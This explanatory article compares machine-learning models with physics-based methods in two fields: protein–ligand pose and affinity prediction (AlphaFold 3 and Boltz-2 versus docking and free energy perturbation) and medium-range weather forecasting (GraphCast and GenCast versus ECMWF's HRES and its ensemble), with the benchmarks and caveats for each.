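Chemists express affinity as a dissociation constant, K_d, the concentration of free ligand at which half the protein molecules have a ligand bound. It corresponds to a binding free energy, ΔG = RT ln K_d, where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. At room temperature, a tenfold increase in K_d raises ΔG by about 1.4 kcal/mol.

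FEP usually compares two similar ligands, A and B. It calculates the free energy needed to turn A into B, once inside the protein and once in water. The difference between the two results shows which ligand binds more tightly. Each calculation uses the formula

ΔG(A→B) = −kT ln ⟨ exp[ −(U_B − U_A) / kT ] ⟩_A.

U_A and U_B are the energies of the same arrangement of atoms with ligand A or ligand B in place. The angle brackets stand for an average over many snapshots from a simulation of A, and kT is about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature.

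The exponential gives rare snapshots a large weight. Suppose that swapping A for B raises the energy by 3 kcal/mol in 99 snapshots out of 100 and lowers it by 1 kcal/mol in the remaining one. The formula gives a free energy difference of about 1.7 kcal/mol. A shorter simulation that missed the rare snapshot would give 3.0, which changes the predicted affinity about ninefold.

Researchers therefore divide the change from A to B into small stages and simulate each one long enough for the rare arrangements to appear. A typical calculation might use 12 stages in the protein and 12 in water, each covering 5 nanoseconds in steps of 2 femtoseconds. The computer must then recalculate the forces on tens of thousands of atoms 60 million times.

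### How co-folding models work

Co-folding models predict the protein and the ligand together. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaFold 3, which needs only the protein's amino acid sequence and a line of text encoding the ligand's chemical structure. Like AlphaFold 2, it builds a table of pairs, but its table also includes the ligand's atoms.

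A second part of the network, the diffusion module, turns the table into coordinates. During training, the developers add random noise to the atom positions of known complexes, and the network learns to recover the true positions. To make a prediction, AlphaFold 3 starts from random atom positions and removes the noise in many small steps. It normally produces 25 structures this way and selects the one it rates as most reliable.

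No hand-written rule makes these structures chemically possible. AlphaFold 3 occasionally makes atoms overlap or builds part of a ligand as its mirror image.

Boltz-2 (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025) is a freely available model of the same type with an added module that predicts affinity. Its developers trained that module on public data, including about 1.2 million affinity values for some 600,000 compounds and 2,000 groups of similar proteins.

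### Poses: from PoseBusters to AlphaFold 3

Researchers usually count a pose as correct if its root mean square deviation is below 2 Å. Several early neural networks beat docking by this standard, but their poses were often physically impossible. In *PoseBusters*, Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023) added checks for problems such as impossible bond lengths and collisions with the protein. They also assembled 308 complexes released since 2021, which the networks had not seen in training.

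On an older test set that overlapped with the training data, the network DiffDock placed 72% of ligands correctly, compared with 58% for Vina. Also requiring valid chemistry cut DiffDock's score to 47% and Vina's only to 56%. On the new complexes, Vina succeeded 58% of the time and DiffDock 12%. Adjusting the networks' poses with a conventional force field repaired many of them, but physics-based docking still predicted poses better in 2023.

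AlphaFold 3 reversed that result a year later. Abramson and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on structures released by September 2019 and tested it on the 428 complexes in the first version of the PoseBusters set. It placed about 76% of the ligands correctly, compared with about 52% for Vina.

The inputs favored Vina, which was given the pocket's location and the experimental structure of the protein, with the pocket already shaped around the ligand. AlphaFold 3 had to predict both from the sequence. A drug designer testing a new molecule would not have that experimental structure, so the 24-point gap understates AlphaFold 3's practical advantage on these complexes.

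### Poses in CASP16

Docking had a more realistic starting point in the 2024 round of CASP, which included 229 complexes, nearly all from pharmaceutical companies' drug projects. AlphaFold 3 was not yet publicly available for this task, so Gilson and colleagues ran it after the contest, along with Vina and Boltz-1, the predecessor of Boltz-2. They ran Vina with its default settings, docking each ligand into a model of the protein built from a related structure.

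The table gives each method's average score, where 1 means all distances between the ligand and the surrounding protein atoms are right. ClusPro, the best entrant in the blind contest, used similar complexes from the Protein Data Bank as templates.

| Method | All targets | Autotaxin (189) | Mpro (20) | Chymase (17) | Cathepsin G (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
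| ClusPro | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Boltz-1 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| AutoDock Vina | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

AlphaFold 3 scored more than twice as high as Vina overall. It did worst on the coronavirus enzyme Mpro, largely because it gave no result for four ligands that bond chemically to the protein, and missing results counted as zero. Vina gave no result for these four either. Without them, AlphaFold 3 would average about 0.79 on Mpro and Vina about 0.48.

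These averages depend heavily on one protein, autotaxin, which accounts for more than four fifths of the targets. Boltz-1 matched AlphaFold 3 on chymase but did much worse on autotaxin, so even models with similar designs can perform very differently. Gilson and colleagues expect that Vina would have done better with settings tuned for each protein.

### How much of the lead is memory

The main proteins in CASP16 were already well represented in the Protein Data Bank, so a model could do well by recalling a similar complex instead of working out how a new ligand binds. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with Runs N' Poses, a new set of 2,600 complexes released after the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3 and three similar models.

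For each complex, they looked for the most similar one in the training data. Their similarity score multiplies the share of the pocket the two complexes have in common by the overlap between their ligand poses. If 80% of the pocket matches and the ligand overlap is 0.5, the score is 40 out of 100.

All four models became less accurate as similarity to their training data fell. They usually still found the right pocket and predicted most of its shape well, but they often placed unfamiliar ligands wrongly. On this similarity measure, 87% of the PoseBusters complexes score above 50, which helps explain why co-folding models do so well on that benchmark. Boltz-2 has a later training cutoff than Boltz-1 and learned from over 25,000 more structures, but it was no better on complexes equally unlike its training data.

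Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar complexes are harder for every method by docking the ligands into the experimental structures with Glide, a commercial program. Docking worked about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes were not physically harder. However, Glide had the correct pocket shape from the experimental structures. When it used AlphaFold 3's predicted protein structures instead, its results also worsened as similarity fell, and on familiar complexes they were worse than AlphaFold 3's own.

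The researchers also tried copying the ligand's pose from the most similar training complex and adjusting it slightly. On familiar complexes, this came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy. The result overstates how well copying works, because they used the true answer to choose which complex to copy. Even so, it suggests that much of AlphaFold 3's success on familiar complexes requires little more than finding the right training complex.

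Other tests show that AlphaFold 3 can also predict binding accurately without close precedents. In CASP16, Gilson and colleagues found no correlation between its accuracy and each target's similarity to known complexes. One target, the human protein WDR55, had no known binding site and no similar complex in the archive, yet AlphaFold 3 placed its ligand to within 0.48 Å.

*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports a larger test on a single coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 put 94% of the ligands in the right part of the pocket, compared with 83% for the docking program DOCK3.7. Co-folding also reproduced poses of ligands unlike those in its training data. Because the test used only one protein, these results apply to new ligands but not necessarily to new pockets.

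Learned models are also improving on unfamiliar complexes. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company spun out of Google DeepMind, announced a system called IsoDDE. It succeeded on 50% of the Runs N' Poses complexes least like the training data, compared with 23.3% for AlphaFold 3, according to *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*.

Learned models' lead over docking in predicting poses is therefore large when the ligand and pocket resemble known ones, and larger still when the protein has no experimental structure. The lead is small or uncertain for unfamiliar ligands. Docking probably still beats AlphaFold 3 when a chemist has a structure of the pocket in the right shape and the ligand binds in an unfamiliar way. Škrinjar and colleagues think an experienced chemist could often come close to these conditions by preparing the protein carefully.

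### Affinity: Boltz-2 against free energy perturbation

Affinity tests often report the Pearson correlation, r, between predicted and measured values. If the values are plotted against each other, r is 1 when the points lie on a rising line and 0 when they show no linear relationship. Passaro and colleagues tested Boltz-2 on two collections commonly used to evaluate free energy perturbation (FEP). On four well-studied proteins, it averaged r = 0.66, higher than every physical method they tried that needs little computation and approaching the best FEP results. On the larger OpenFE collection of 876 measurements, its r was about 0.62, close to that of a widely used open-source FEP program.

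Boltz-2 ran more than 1,000 times faster than FEP. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* gives the running time of FEP as hours to days per molecule, and that of recent co-folding models as minutes. If FEP takes ten hours per molecule, a thousandfold speedup reduces that to 36 seconds. One of the compound libraries that Passaro and colleagues screened contained 460,160 molecules. At those speeds, a single machine would need 525 years to process the library with FEP and about half a year with the faster method.

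Similarity to the training data matters here too. Passaro and colleagues removed proteins from the affinity training data if at least 90% of their sequence matched a protein in the FEP collections. A protein with an 85% match could stay, even though its binding pocket might be almost identical to that of the FEP protein.

In *STORM* (2026), a set of models given only the ligand's chemical structure, and no information about the protein, reached r = 0.51 on OpenFE. Ligand structure alone can help predict binding because larger molecules, for example, often bind more tightly by making more contacts. A model could therefore achieve much of a 0.62 correlation by learning from the ligands alone.

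CASP16, a blind test, shows the same effect. The assessors scored each group's ranking of 122 compounds by affinity with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The best group scored 0.39, ordering about 70% of pairs correctly. Ranking the compounds by molecular weight did almost as well. Because the measured affinities contain errors, even a perfect method would score only about 0.73, or 86% of pairs correct.

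Boltz-2 later outperformed every CASP16 entry on the original set of 140 affinities, without any adjustment for the task. But none of the entrants had used FEP, so this result doesn't compare Boltz-2 with FEP. Seeing the experimental structures did not help the entrants. Their main problem was predicting affinity from a structure, which FEP does by simulation.

### Newer tests of affinity prediction

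Passaro and colleagues also tested Boltz-2 on eight confidential datasets from the drug company Recursion. It exceeded r = 0.55 on three but performed poorly on the other five. They point out that FEP's performance also varies from protein to protein and is poor on some types without special preparation.

*Evaluating Machine Learning Affinity Prediction Methods on Novel Lead Optimization Data* directly compares learned and physics-based methods on new inhibitors of the enzyme 15-PGDH. For compounds with a modified core, the rank correlation with experiment was 0.68 for Boltz-2, 0.64 for the commercial program FEP+ and 0.55 for Vina's scoring function. The sample was too small to show whether Boltz-2 or FEP+ was better. Boltz-2's predictions also fell within a narrow range, apparently because similar molecules in its training data had affinities in that range. It ranked these compounds well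 but could not predict how much more tightly one bound than another.

Results on eight older FEP test proteins were more uneven. FEP+ had correlations above 0.7 on most of them, according to *Could statistical potential models achieve comparable or better performance than deep learning*. Boltz-2 did better than FEP+ on four proteins, but its correlation was negative on the enzyme BACE1, so it tended to rank weaker binders higher. A chemist starting on a new protein cannot tell which kind of result to expect.

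Boltz-2 has a clearer advantage over docking when the task is to find any binders in a large library. In Passaro and colleagues' tests, the top 0.5% of its ranking contained 18.4 times as many binders as a random selection would. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reviews an independent test in which Boltz-2 ranked a random binder above a random non-binder about 75% of the time, while docking programs managed 58% to 65%. But on a different set of ten proteins, Boltz-2 was barely better than two commercial docking programs at predicting affinity and took longer to run.

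The same review describes a more basic problem with Boltz-2, whose predicted affinity hardly changed when researchers altered the ligand's pose or mutated the amino acids lining the pocket. Such changes should often weaken binding, so the result suggests that Boltz-2 interpolates between known measurements instead of calculating physical interactions. However, one researcher found that Boltz-2 did not reproduce an error in its own training data, and argued that it had learned some physics. Both findings could be true, since a model can correct an odd data point by comparing it with similar ones and still miss the effect of a mutation it has rarely seen.

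Boltz-2's developers screened two libraries for molecules that bind the protein TYK2. They had no laboratory measurements, so they checked the top candidates with a form of free energy perturbation (FEP) that calculates the affinity of one ligand at a time. The simulations predicted that 18 of the top 20 compounds would bind and that none of ten random ones would. TYK2 was a favorable case because both Boltz-2 and FEP had already performed well on it.

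Isomorphic Labs reports that IsoDDE beats all other deep learning methods, including Boltz-2, on the two FEP collections and the CASP16 affinities, and that it can exceed the accuracy of FEP. Unlike FEP, it does not need an experimental structure as a starting point. The company is keeping the system private, and Scientific American reported that developers of open tools had to guess how to match it. The affinity tests were retrospective, so they do not show how well IsoDDE would work on projects like Recursion's, where Boltz-2 often did poorly.

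For affinity prediction, the largest gap is in speed. Boltz-2 was about as accurate as FEP+ on the 15-PGDH compounds and much faster. The accuracy gap between the best learned models and FEP is small on well-studied proteins, and IsoDDE has shifted it in favor of deep learning. Docking ranks similar compounds much less accurately than either approach on most tests, though not all.

Physics-based methods still have the advantage over openly available models on proteins where those models fail, such as BACE1. They probably also have it for mutated pockets, because a simulation recalculates the forces after every change. Boltz-2's affinity module leaves out water molecules and ions, which can hold a ligand in place. But FEP needs an accurate starting structure. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* notes that a predicted complex can meet the usual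 2 Å standard and still make FEP fail, because a few misplaced atoms create barriers that the simulation cannot cross.

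## Ten-day weather forecasts: GraphCast and the European physics model

Weather forecasting offers far more data than drug binding for training and testing models, because forecasters can check every prediction against the weather that followed. For decades the most accurate forecasts came from numerical weather prediction (NWP), which solves the equations of the atmosphere on a grid. The leading physics-based forecast for the next ten days was HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

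In 2023 GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, had lower errors than HRES, the European physics model, on about 90% of the quantities its developers compared. In a later test, its five-day forecast of surface wind was about as accurate as a 4.4-day forecast from HRES. Newer learned systems now outperform GraphCast, but its comparison with HRES remains one of the best-checked cases of a neural network outperforming a physics model, because other researchers have repeated it under stricter conditions.

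### How numerical weather prediction works

NWP has two steps. Data assimilation estimates the present state of the atmosphere, and a forecast model then steps that state forward in time.

Observations alone cannot supply the starting state, because they leave large gaps, especially over the oceans. Weather services therefore combine them with a short forecast from a few hours earlier. Suppose that forecast gives 12 °C at some location, with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer reads 14 °C, with a typical error of 2 °C. The best estimate weights each value by the inverse square of its error:

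(12/1² + 14/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 12.4 °C.

Real data assimilation does something similar for the whole atmosphere at once, using millions of observations. Meteorologists call the result the analysis, and ECMWF produces a new one every six hours.

The forecast model applies the laws of conservation of momentum, mass, energy and water to each cell of a grid. For example, wind of speed u blowing in direction x changes the temperature T at a fixed point at the rate

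∂T/∂t = −u × ∂T/∂x.

If a west wind blows at 10 metres per second and the air gets 2 °C colder for every 100 km farther west, the temperature falls by 0.72 °C in an hour. The model calculates changes of this kind for all its variables, updates every cell and repeats this until it reaches day ten. Turbulence, cloud droplets and many thunderstorms are too small for the grid, so the model approximates their effects with simplified formulas, which are a persistent source of error.

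HRES has a grid spacing of about 0.1°, or 9 km, and 137 vertical levels. ECMWF can make it more accurate by using more computing power or finding better formulas. However, *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a model has no direct way to learn from decades of archived weather.

### The training data

GraphCast learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis of past global weather. ECMWF made ERA5 by running data assimilation on historical observations with a single version of its model, the one it had used for most of 2016. ERA5 provides a complete map of the atmosphere for every hour, on a grid of 0.25°, or about 28 km at the equator. GraphCast's developers used the years 1979 to 2017 at six-hour intervals. Adding 1959 to 1978 brought little benefit, probably because there were few satellite observations in those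 years.

In ERA5, the physics model fills the gaps between observations, and new observations correct the model in every 12-hour window. GraphCast therefore learned from an estimate of how the weather developed rather than from ten-day physics forecasts. That is why it could become more accurate than the kind of model that helped produce its training data.

### How GraphCast makes a forecast

GraphCast describes the weather with 227 numbers at each grid point. Five describe conditions near the surface: temperature, two components of the wind, air pressure and precipitation. The other 222 are the values of six quantities, including temperature, humidity and wind, at 37 heights. Meteorologists label these heights by air pressure in hectopascals (hPa), with 1000 hPa near the ground, 500 hPa at about 5.5 km and 50 hPa at about 20 km. The grid has just over a million points, so describing the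 weather at one moment takes 235,680,480 numbers.

The input consists of two states, the current one and the one six hours earlier, which together show how the weather is moving. In early experiments two states worked better than one, while a third did not help enough to justify the extra memory. GraphCast also receives information that nobody needs to forecast, such as the height of the terrain, the time of day and the incoming sunlight. It calculates the change over the next six hours and adds it to the current state X:

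X(t + 6 h) = X(t) + GraphCast[X(t), X(t − 6 h)].

The new state then becomes an input for the next step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast.

GraphCast is a graph neural network, which passes information only along chosen links between points. The attention mechanism in AlphaFold 2 compares every element with every other, which for a million grid points would take about a trillion comparisons in each layer. GraphCast first transfers the data from the grid to a mesh of 40,962 nodes, spaced almost evenly over the globe. The developers built this mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces, by splitting every triangle into four, six times in succession. They kept the links from every stage, so the mesh connects nodes about 7,000 km apart as well as neighbours about 110 km apart.

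GraphCast then runs through 16 layers. In each one it updates all the links and all the nodes:

change in link = f(link, sending node, receiving node),

change in node = g(node, sum of the changes in its incoming links).

Here f and g are small neural networks. Each layer applies the same f and g everywhere on Earth, just as the same equations of physics hold everywhere. A final step transfers the result back to the grid.

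The long links let distant regions influence each other within one six-hour step, whereas 16 of the shortest links would cover only about 1,800 km. When Lam and colleagues trained a version without the long links, it did worse on nearly everything and no longer beat HRES at predicting geopotential in the first five days. Geopotential is a measure of the height of a pressure level and shows where the large high- and low-pressure systems are.

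Training minimised a weighted average of squared errors,

loss = average of aᵢ × sⱼ × wⱼ × (predicted value − ERA5 value)²,

over all grid points i and variables j. The factor aᵢ is the area of the grid cell, and sⱼ puts variables with different units on a common scale. The weight wⱼ expresses how much the developers cared about each variable, and they gave more weight to levels near the ground. For most of the training, GraphCast predicted a single step. In the final phase the developers chained together between 2 and 12 steps, so that it would also learn to limit the errors that build up when it runs on its own output. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks.

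### The comparison with HRES

The main test was retrospective and used data from 2018, but Lam and colleagues did not look at any data from that year onwards until they had settled GraphCast's design. They adapted the scorecard that ECMWF uses to judge new versions of its own model. Their version had 1,380 targets, made up of 69 combinations of variable and height at 20 lead times, one every 12 hours up to ten days.

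GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES on 90.3% of these targets, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9%. For geopotential at 500 hPa, its error was about 7% to 14% lower. The preprint, *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), reports a similar share, 90.0%, but its total is 2,760 targets because it counted lead times every six hours.

The 12-hour spacing helped keep the comparison fair. At midnight and noon UTC, ERA5 includes observations from up to nine hours later, while HRES's starting analysis includes observations from only up to three hours later. A network that started from ERA5 at those times would therefore have had data from the period it was supposed to predict. Lam and colleagues started GraphCast at 06:00 and 18:00, when both datasets include observations from up to three hours later. They scored GraphCast against ERA5, and HRES against ECMWF's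 own analyses, so that neither model began with an error.

The one remaining difference probably worked against GraphCast. HRES forecasts from 06:00 and 18:00 stop after 3.75 days, so for longer lead times the researchers had to use those from midnight and noon, which tend to be slightly more accurate.

HRES was more accurate than GraphCast mainly in the stratosphere, the layer above most of the weather. With the 50 hPa level excluded, GraphCast was significantly better on 96.9% of the remaining targets, and with the 100 hPa level also excluded, it was significantly better on 99.7%. Much of its weakness in the stratosphere is explained by how the developers weighted the training loss, because levels at 50 hPa and higher altitudes made up only 0.66% of the total. When they later changed the weights, GraphCast improved at these altitudes and remained better overall. The overall figure of 90%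 depends partly on how many high-altitude targets the scorecard includes.

At lead times of 12 to 24 hours, HRES was also better than GraphCast at predicting weather features between about 200 and 2,000 km across, for several variables including temperature and wind at 500 hPa.

### What the lower error is worth

A 10% reduction in error is easier to judge as a difference in lead time, meaning how much earlier in the forecast HRES reaches the same error. Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, provide figures for this comparison for wind speed ten metres above the ground. They started both models from the same ECMWF analysis and scored them against ERA5, using 702 forecasts from 2020.

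On day 5, the global RMSE was 1.74 metres per second for GraphCast and 1.93 for HRES. HRES had an error of 1.29 on day 3, so its error grew by about 0.32 per day in between. It reached 1.74 after

3 + (1.74 − 1.29) / 0.32 = 4.4 days.

GraphCast's five-day forecast was therefore as good as a 4.4-day forecast from HRES, a gain of about 14 hours. The table shows the same calculation for other lead times.

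| Lead time | GraphCast RMSE (m/s) | HRES RMSE (m/s) | Reduction in error | Lead time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.12 | 1.29 | 13% | 0.6 days |
| 5 days | 1.74 | 1.93 | 10% | 0.6 days |
| 7 days | 2.33 | 2.50 | 7% | 0.6 days |
| 10 days | 2.89 | 3.01 | 4% | 0.7 days |

GraphCast's gain in lead time hardly changes over the forecast, although its percentage advantage in error shrinks. Errors grow more slowly late in the forecast, so the same difference in error corresponds to more hours of lead time. For temperature two metres above the ground, the gain on day 5 was about 0.75 days. Physics-based forecasts have historically gained roughly one day of lead time per decade, so GraphCast's advantage was comparable to several years of progress.

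This test favors GraphCast in two ways. Its developers trained it to reproduce ERA5, which was also the ground truth for scoring the forecasts. The comparison also used a coarse 1.5° grid (about 170 km), which removes fine detail that HRES can represent but GraphCast cannot.

### Computing cost

GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU. HRES, the European physics model, takes about an hour on a cluster with 11,664 processor cores. HRES therefore uses roughly 700,000 core-minutes and GraphCast less than one chip-minute, but the ratio of those numbers is not a speedup.

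HRES, the physics model, produces a much more detailed forecast than GraphCast. It covers about six times as many points on the map and 3.7 times as many levels, and it delivers 124 snapshots of the coming ten days, including one for every hour of the first 90, while GraphCast delivers 40. Running the physics model on GraphCast's grid, with time steps 2.5 times as long, would cut the work about 16-fold. Also using only 37 levels might bring the total saving to nearly 60-fold, leaving about 12,000 core-minutes. But this coarser model would be less accurate than HRES, which was already less accurate than GraphCast. Because no setting of the physics model in this comparison matches GraphCast's accuracy, the speed gap at equal accuracy can't be calculated exactly.

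The other reason is that a TPU can do as much low-precision arithmetic as hundreds or even thousands of ordinary cores. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, mention speedups of up to 10,000 to 50,000 times for learned weather models, but any such figure depends on how one counts chips and cores.

Training GraphCast took four weeks on 32 chips, or about 21,500 chip-hours. If one chip did the work of 1,000 cores, GraphCast would save as much computation as its training used after about 1,850 forecasts, or two and a half years at two ten-day forecasts a day. It would reach that point sooner if many people used the same model, and DeepMind has published GraphCast's code and trained weights. This estimate excludes the resources used to produce ERA5, which ECMWF had already created for other purposes.

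### Smoothing

The main objection to GraphCast's lead in accuracy is that RMSE rewards smooth forecasts, as in the earlier example where a wind forecast of 20 metres per second scored better than a guess of either 10 or 30. For any forecast x of an uncertain outcome,

expected squared error = variance of the outcome + (x − mean outcome)².

Forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes gives the lowest expected squared error, so training on squared error pushes GraphCast towards that mean, especially at long lead times. A storm that might pass either north or south of a city then tends to appear in the forecast as a weak, broad storm over both areas. The equations in HRES instead keep producing one sharp storm, which may be in the wrong place.

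In the wind example, the smooth forecast had a 29% lower RMSE although it contained no more information. The reductions of 4% to 13% for wind speed are much smaller than that, so RMSE alone cannot show whether GraphCast predicts the weather better or only produces smoother forecasts.

Lam and colleagues tested this by blurring both models' forecasts. Using data from 2017, they found the amount of blurring that minimised each model's RMSE at each lead time, then applied it to the 2018 forecasts. This generally narrowed the gap, but GraphCast still outperformed the physics model on 88.0% of the 1,380 targets. The filter blurred every part of the globe equally, so it could not preserve predictable details along coasts and mountain ranges. This makes the test less reliable for surface temperature, where such details matter most.

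*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) converts both models' forecasts at each location into probabilities with the same statistical method. If a model forecasts 15 °C, for example, the method uses the whole series of forecasts and outcomes to estimate how likely each actual temperature is. The paper then scores these probabilities with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an error measure for probabilistic forecasts.

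Only the order of a model's forecasts matters under this procedure, so shrinking them towards the average, for example by halving every departure from normal, doesn't change the score. The procedure also gives HRES the benefit of the statistical correction that weather services normally apply before they publish a forecast.

GraphCast still beat HRES on surface pressure, temperature and wind at all five lead times from one to ten days. Both models started from the same ECMWF analysis and were scored against it, so ERA5 gave GraphCast no scoring advantage. This result is the best evidence that smoothing does not fully explain GraphCast's lead. It does not hold for every learned model of that generation, since Pangu-Weather, an earlier network, beat HRES on pressure and generally on wind but lost on temperature.

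The method scores one variable at one place at a time, so it does not check whether the whole map is physically consistent. Smoothing is still a defect for users who need to know how strong a storm could get. It is also one reason to treat extremes separately, and *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) found that HRES did better on those.

### Dependence on physics

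GraphCast replaces only the second step of NWP. Its starting states and training data both come from data assimilation, which relies on a physics model to fill the gaps between observations. Without a physics model like ECMWF's, nobody could have trained GraphCast, and it would have no new starting states. Lam and colleagues accept this and describe their work as a complement to traditional methods, not a replacement.

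The version in the 2018 test also could not have issued live forecasts, because ERA5 is released after a delay. DeepMind made an operational version that starts from the same ECMWF analysis as HRES, and trained it further on ECMWF's operational data. Olivetti and Messori used this version, as did Gneiting and colleagues, so GraphCast's lead does not depend on having better starting data than HRES.

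The comparison shows that a network can predict how the atmosphere will change more accurately than the equations in HRES, given the same estimate of its present state. It does not show that a forecasting system without any physics could do the same. GraphCast's advantage also depends on a long record of observations, and a network may need new data to maintain it. The version trained on data up to 2017 was still competitive with HRES in 2021, but retraining on data up to 2020 made it more accurate.

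### Regional tests in Brazil and South Asia

A forecasting model can be accurate on average across the globe and still do poorly in some regions. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (Rowell and Kupssinskü, 2026) compared the operational version of GraphCast with HRES in four areas of Brazil, each about 1,100 km across. It scored both models against ECMWF's analysis for four months between March 2024 and January 2025. In March, October and January, GraphCast was generally more accurate for all three variables tested.

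The exception was southern Brazil in July 2024, when GraphCast's error for geopotential at 500 hPa was 30% larger than that of HRES on day 2 and 52% larger on day 5. GraphCast caught up after about a week. Rowell and Kupssinskü link the larger errors to the fast-moving weather systems that cross the region in winter. But on day 5 GraphCast was still close to HRES on temperature and slightly ahead on humidity, both at a height of about 1.5 km. These results come from a single July, so they may reflect an unusual month rather than a weakness that returns every winter, but they do show that forecasters cannot assume the global advantage applies locally.

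Gupta and colleagues examined a different problem, the use of analyses as the truth. They compared seven learned models, including GraphCast, with measurements from 458 Indian weather stations in 2022. Errors in surface temperature and wind were 15% to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. Tests against ERA5 therefore make learned forecasts look more accurate than they are for someone on the ground. GraphCast's lead over HRES is not necessarily smaller, because a physics-based forecast also gives grid-cell averages, which differ from a thermometer reading at one spot.

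They also compared rainfall forecasts from three of the models with rain gauges during the monsoon. In 2024 GraphCast gave the most accurate next-day forecasts in all four regions they examined, but it underestimated the heaviest rain. AIFS, ECMWF's own learned model, was better at longer lead times that year and came closest to the observed frequency of extreme rain. Across all the variables in the study, AIFS was the most consistent of the seven models.

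GraphCast led only briefly. In the 2020 version of WeatherBench, a standard collection of forecast tests, physics models were clearly better than neural networks at predicting temperature three days ahead. Pangu-Weather challenged HRES in 2022, and GraphCast then beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of the 252 targets reported for Pangu-Weather. By 2025, newer systems had followed GraphCast. They address its main weakness by forecasting a range of possible outcomes, and weather services now run some of them every day.

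## Ensemble forecasts and hurricanes: learned systems in daily use

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same period that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in how they run. Forecasters use it to estimate how likely each outcome is, which they cannot do from a single forecast such as GraphCast's. The leading physics-based example is the IFS ensemble, which consists of about 50 forecasts from ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System.

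In 2024 GenCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, became the first learned ensemble to clearly outperform the IFS ensemble, and Google's newer models are more accurate than GenCast. One of these models made live forecasts during the 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons. It predicted storm paths better than the available physics models and the official US forecasts, but it tends to underestimate the peak strength of the most intense storms.

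### Why forecasters run ensembles

Observations never capture the current state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors grow as the forecast proceeds. Two forecasts that start almost identically may place the same storm hundreds of kilometres apart a week later. ECMWF therefore starts each member of its ensemble from a slightly different state and varies uncertain parts of the model's physics. If a storm passes over a city in 10 of 50 members, the estimated probability is 20%.

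A probability helps people decide when to act. Suppose securing a building site costs $10,000 and would prevent $100,000 of damage if a storm hit. If the probability of a hit is p, securing the site prevents an expected p × $100,000 of damage, which exceeds the cost when p is above 10%. At 20%, the site manager should secure it, even though a single forecast of the most likely outcome would show the storm missing the city.

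Larger ensembles can reveal rarer outcomes. If an outcome has a 1% chance, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 independent members will show it. With 1,000 members, that chance is almost zero. Learned models need little enough computing power to run at that size. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its hurricane forecasts this year use 1,000 members, up from 50. The extra members help only if the model gives rare outcomes roughly the right probability.

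### Scoring an ensemble with CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the error of a forecast that gives a range of outcomes. It is the average distance between the members and the observed value, minus half the average distance between the members themselves:

CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

Here y is the observed value and the x's are the members. The second average runs over all pairs, including each member paired with itself. For a full probability distribution, the formula becomes

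CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − H(z)]² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and H(z) is 0 below the observed value and 1 from there upwards. Lower scores are better. For a single forecast, CRPS is just the absolute error.

In the earlier wind example, tomorrow's wind was equally likely to be 10 or 30 metres per second. The table shows three possible forecasts, each of which gets the same score whichever wind occurs.

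| Forecast (m/s) | Average distance from the outcome | Half the average distance between members | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 and 30 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 and 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The forecast of 20 had a better RMSE even though it never predicts the storm. The ensemble that contains both real possibilities gets a better CRPS, a score that also penalises ensembles that are too wide.

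### How a network produces many futures

GraphCast always gives the same forecast from the same starting state. To produce an ensemble, a network needs a source of randomness.

GenCast is a diffusion model, like the part of AlphaFold 3 that places atoms. Using the two preceding weather states, it starts with random noise and removes the noise in repeated passes through the network until it has a plausible map of the weather 12 hours later. That map becomes an input for the next step, and 30 steps make a 15-day forecast. Starting again with different noise gives another member of the ensemble. The repeated passes make GenCast slow compared with some other learned models.

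WeatherNext 2, GenCast's successor, needs only one pass through the network per step. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. At each six-hour step, 32 random numbers adjust the network's internal layers, so each ensemble member comes from a slightly different version of the network. The developers also trained four networks separately and used each to produce a quarter of the ensemble, to allow for errors in what any one network had learned. A 15-day forecast takes just under a minute on one TPU, an eighth of GenCast's time, although each network is about three times as large as GenCast and takes twice as many steps.

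Training uses CRPS directly. For each example the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, and the training process minimises

loss = ½ × (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½ × |x₁ − x₂|.

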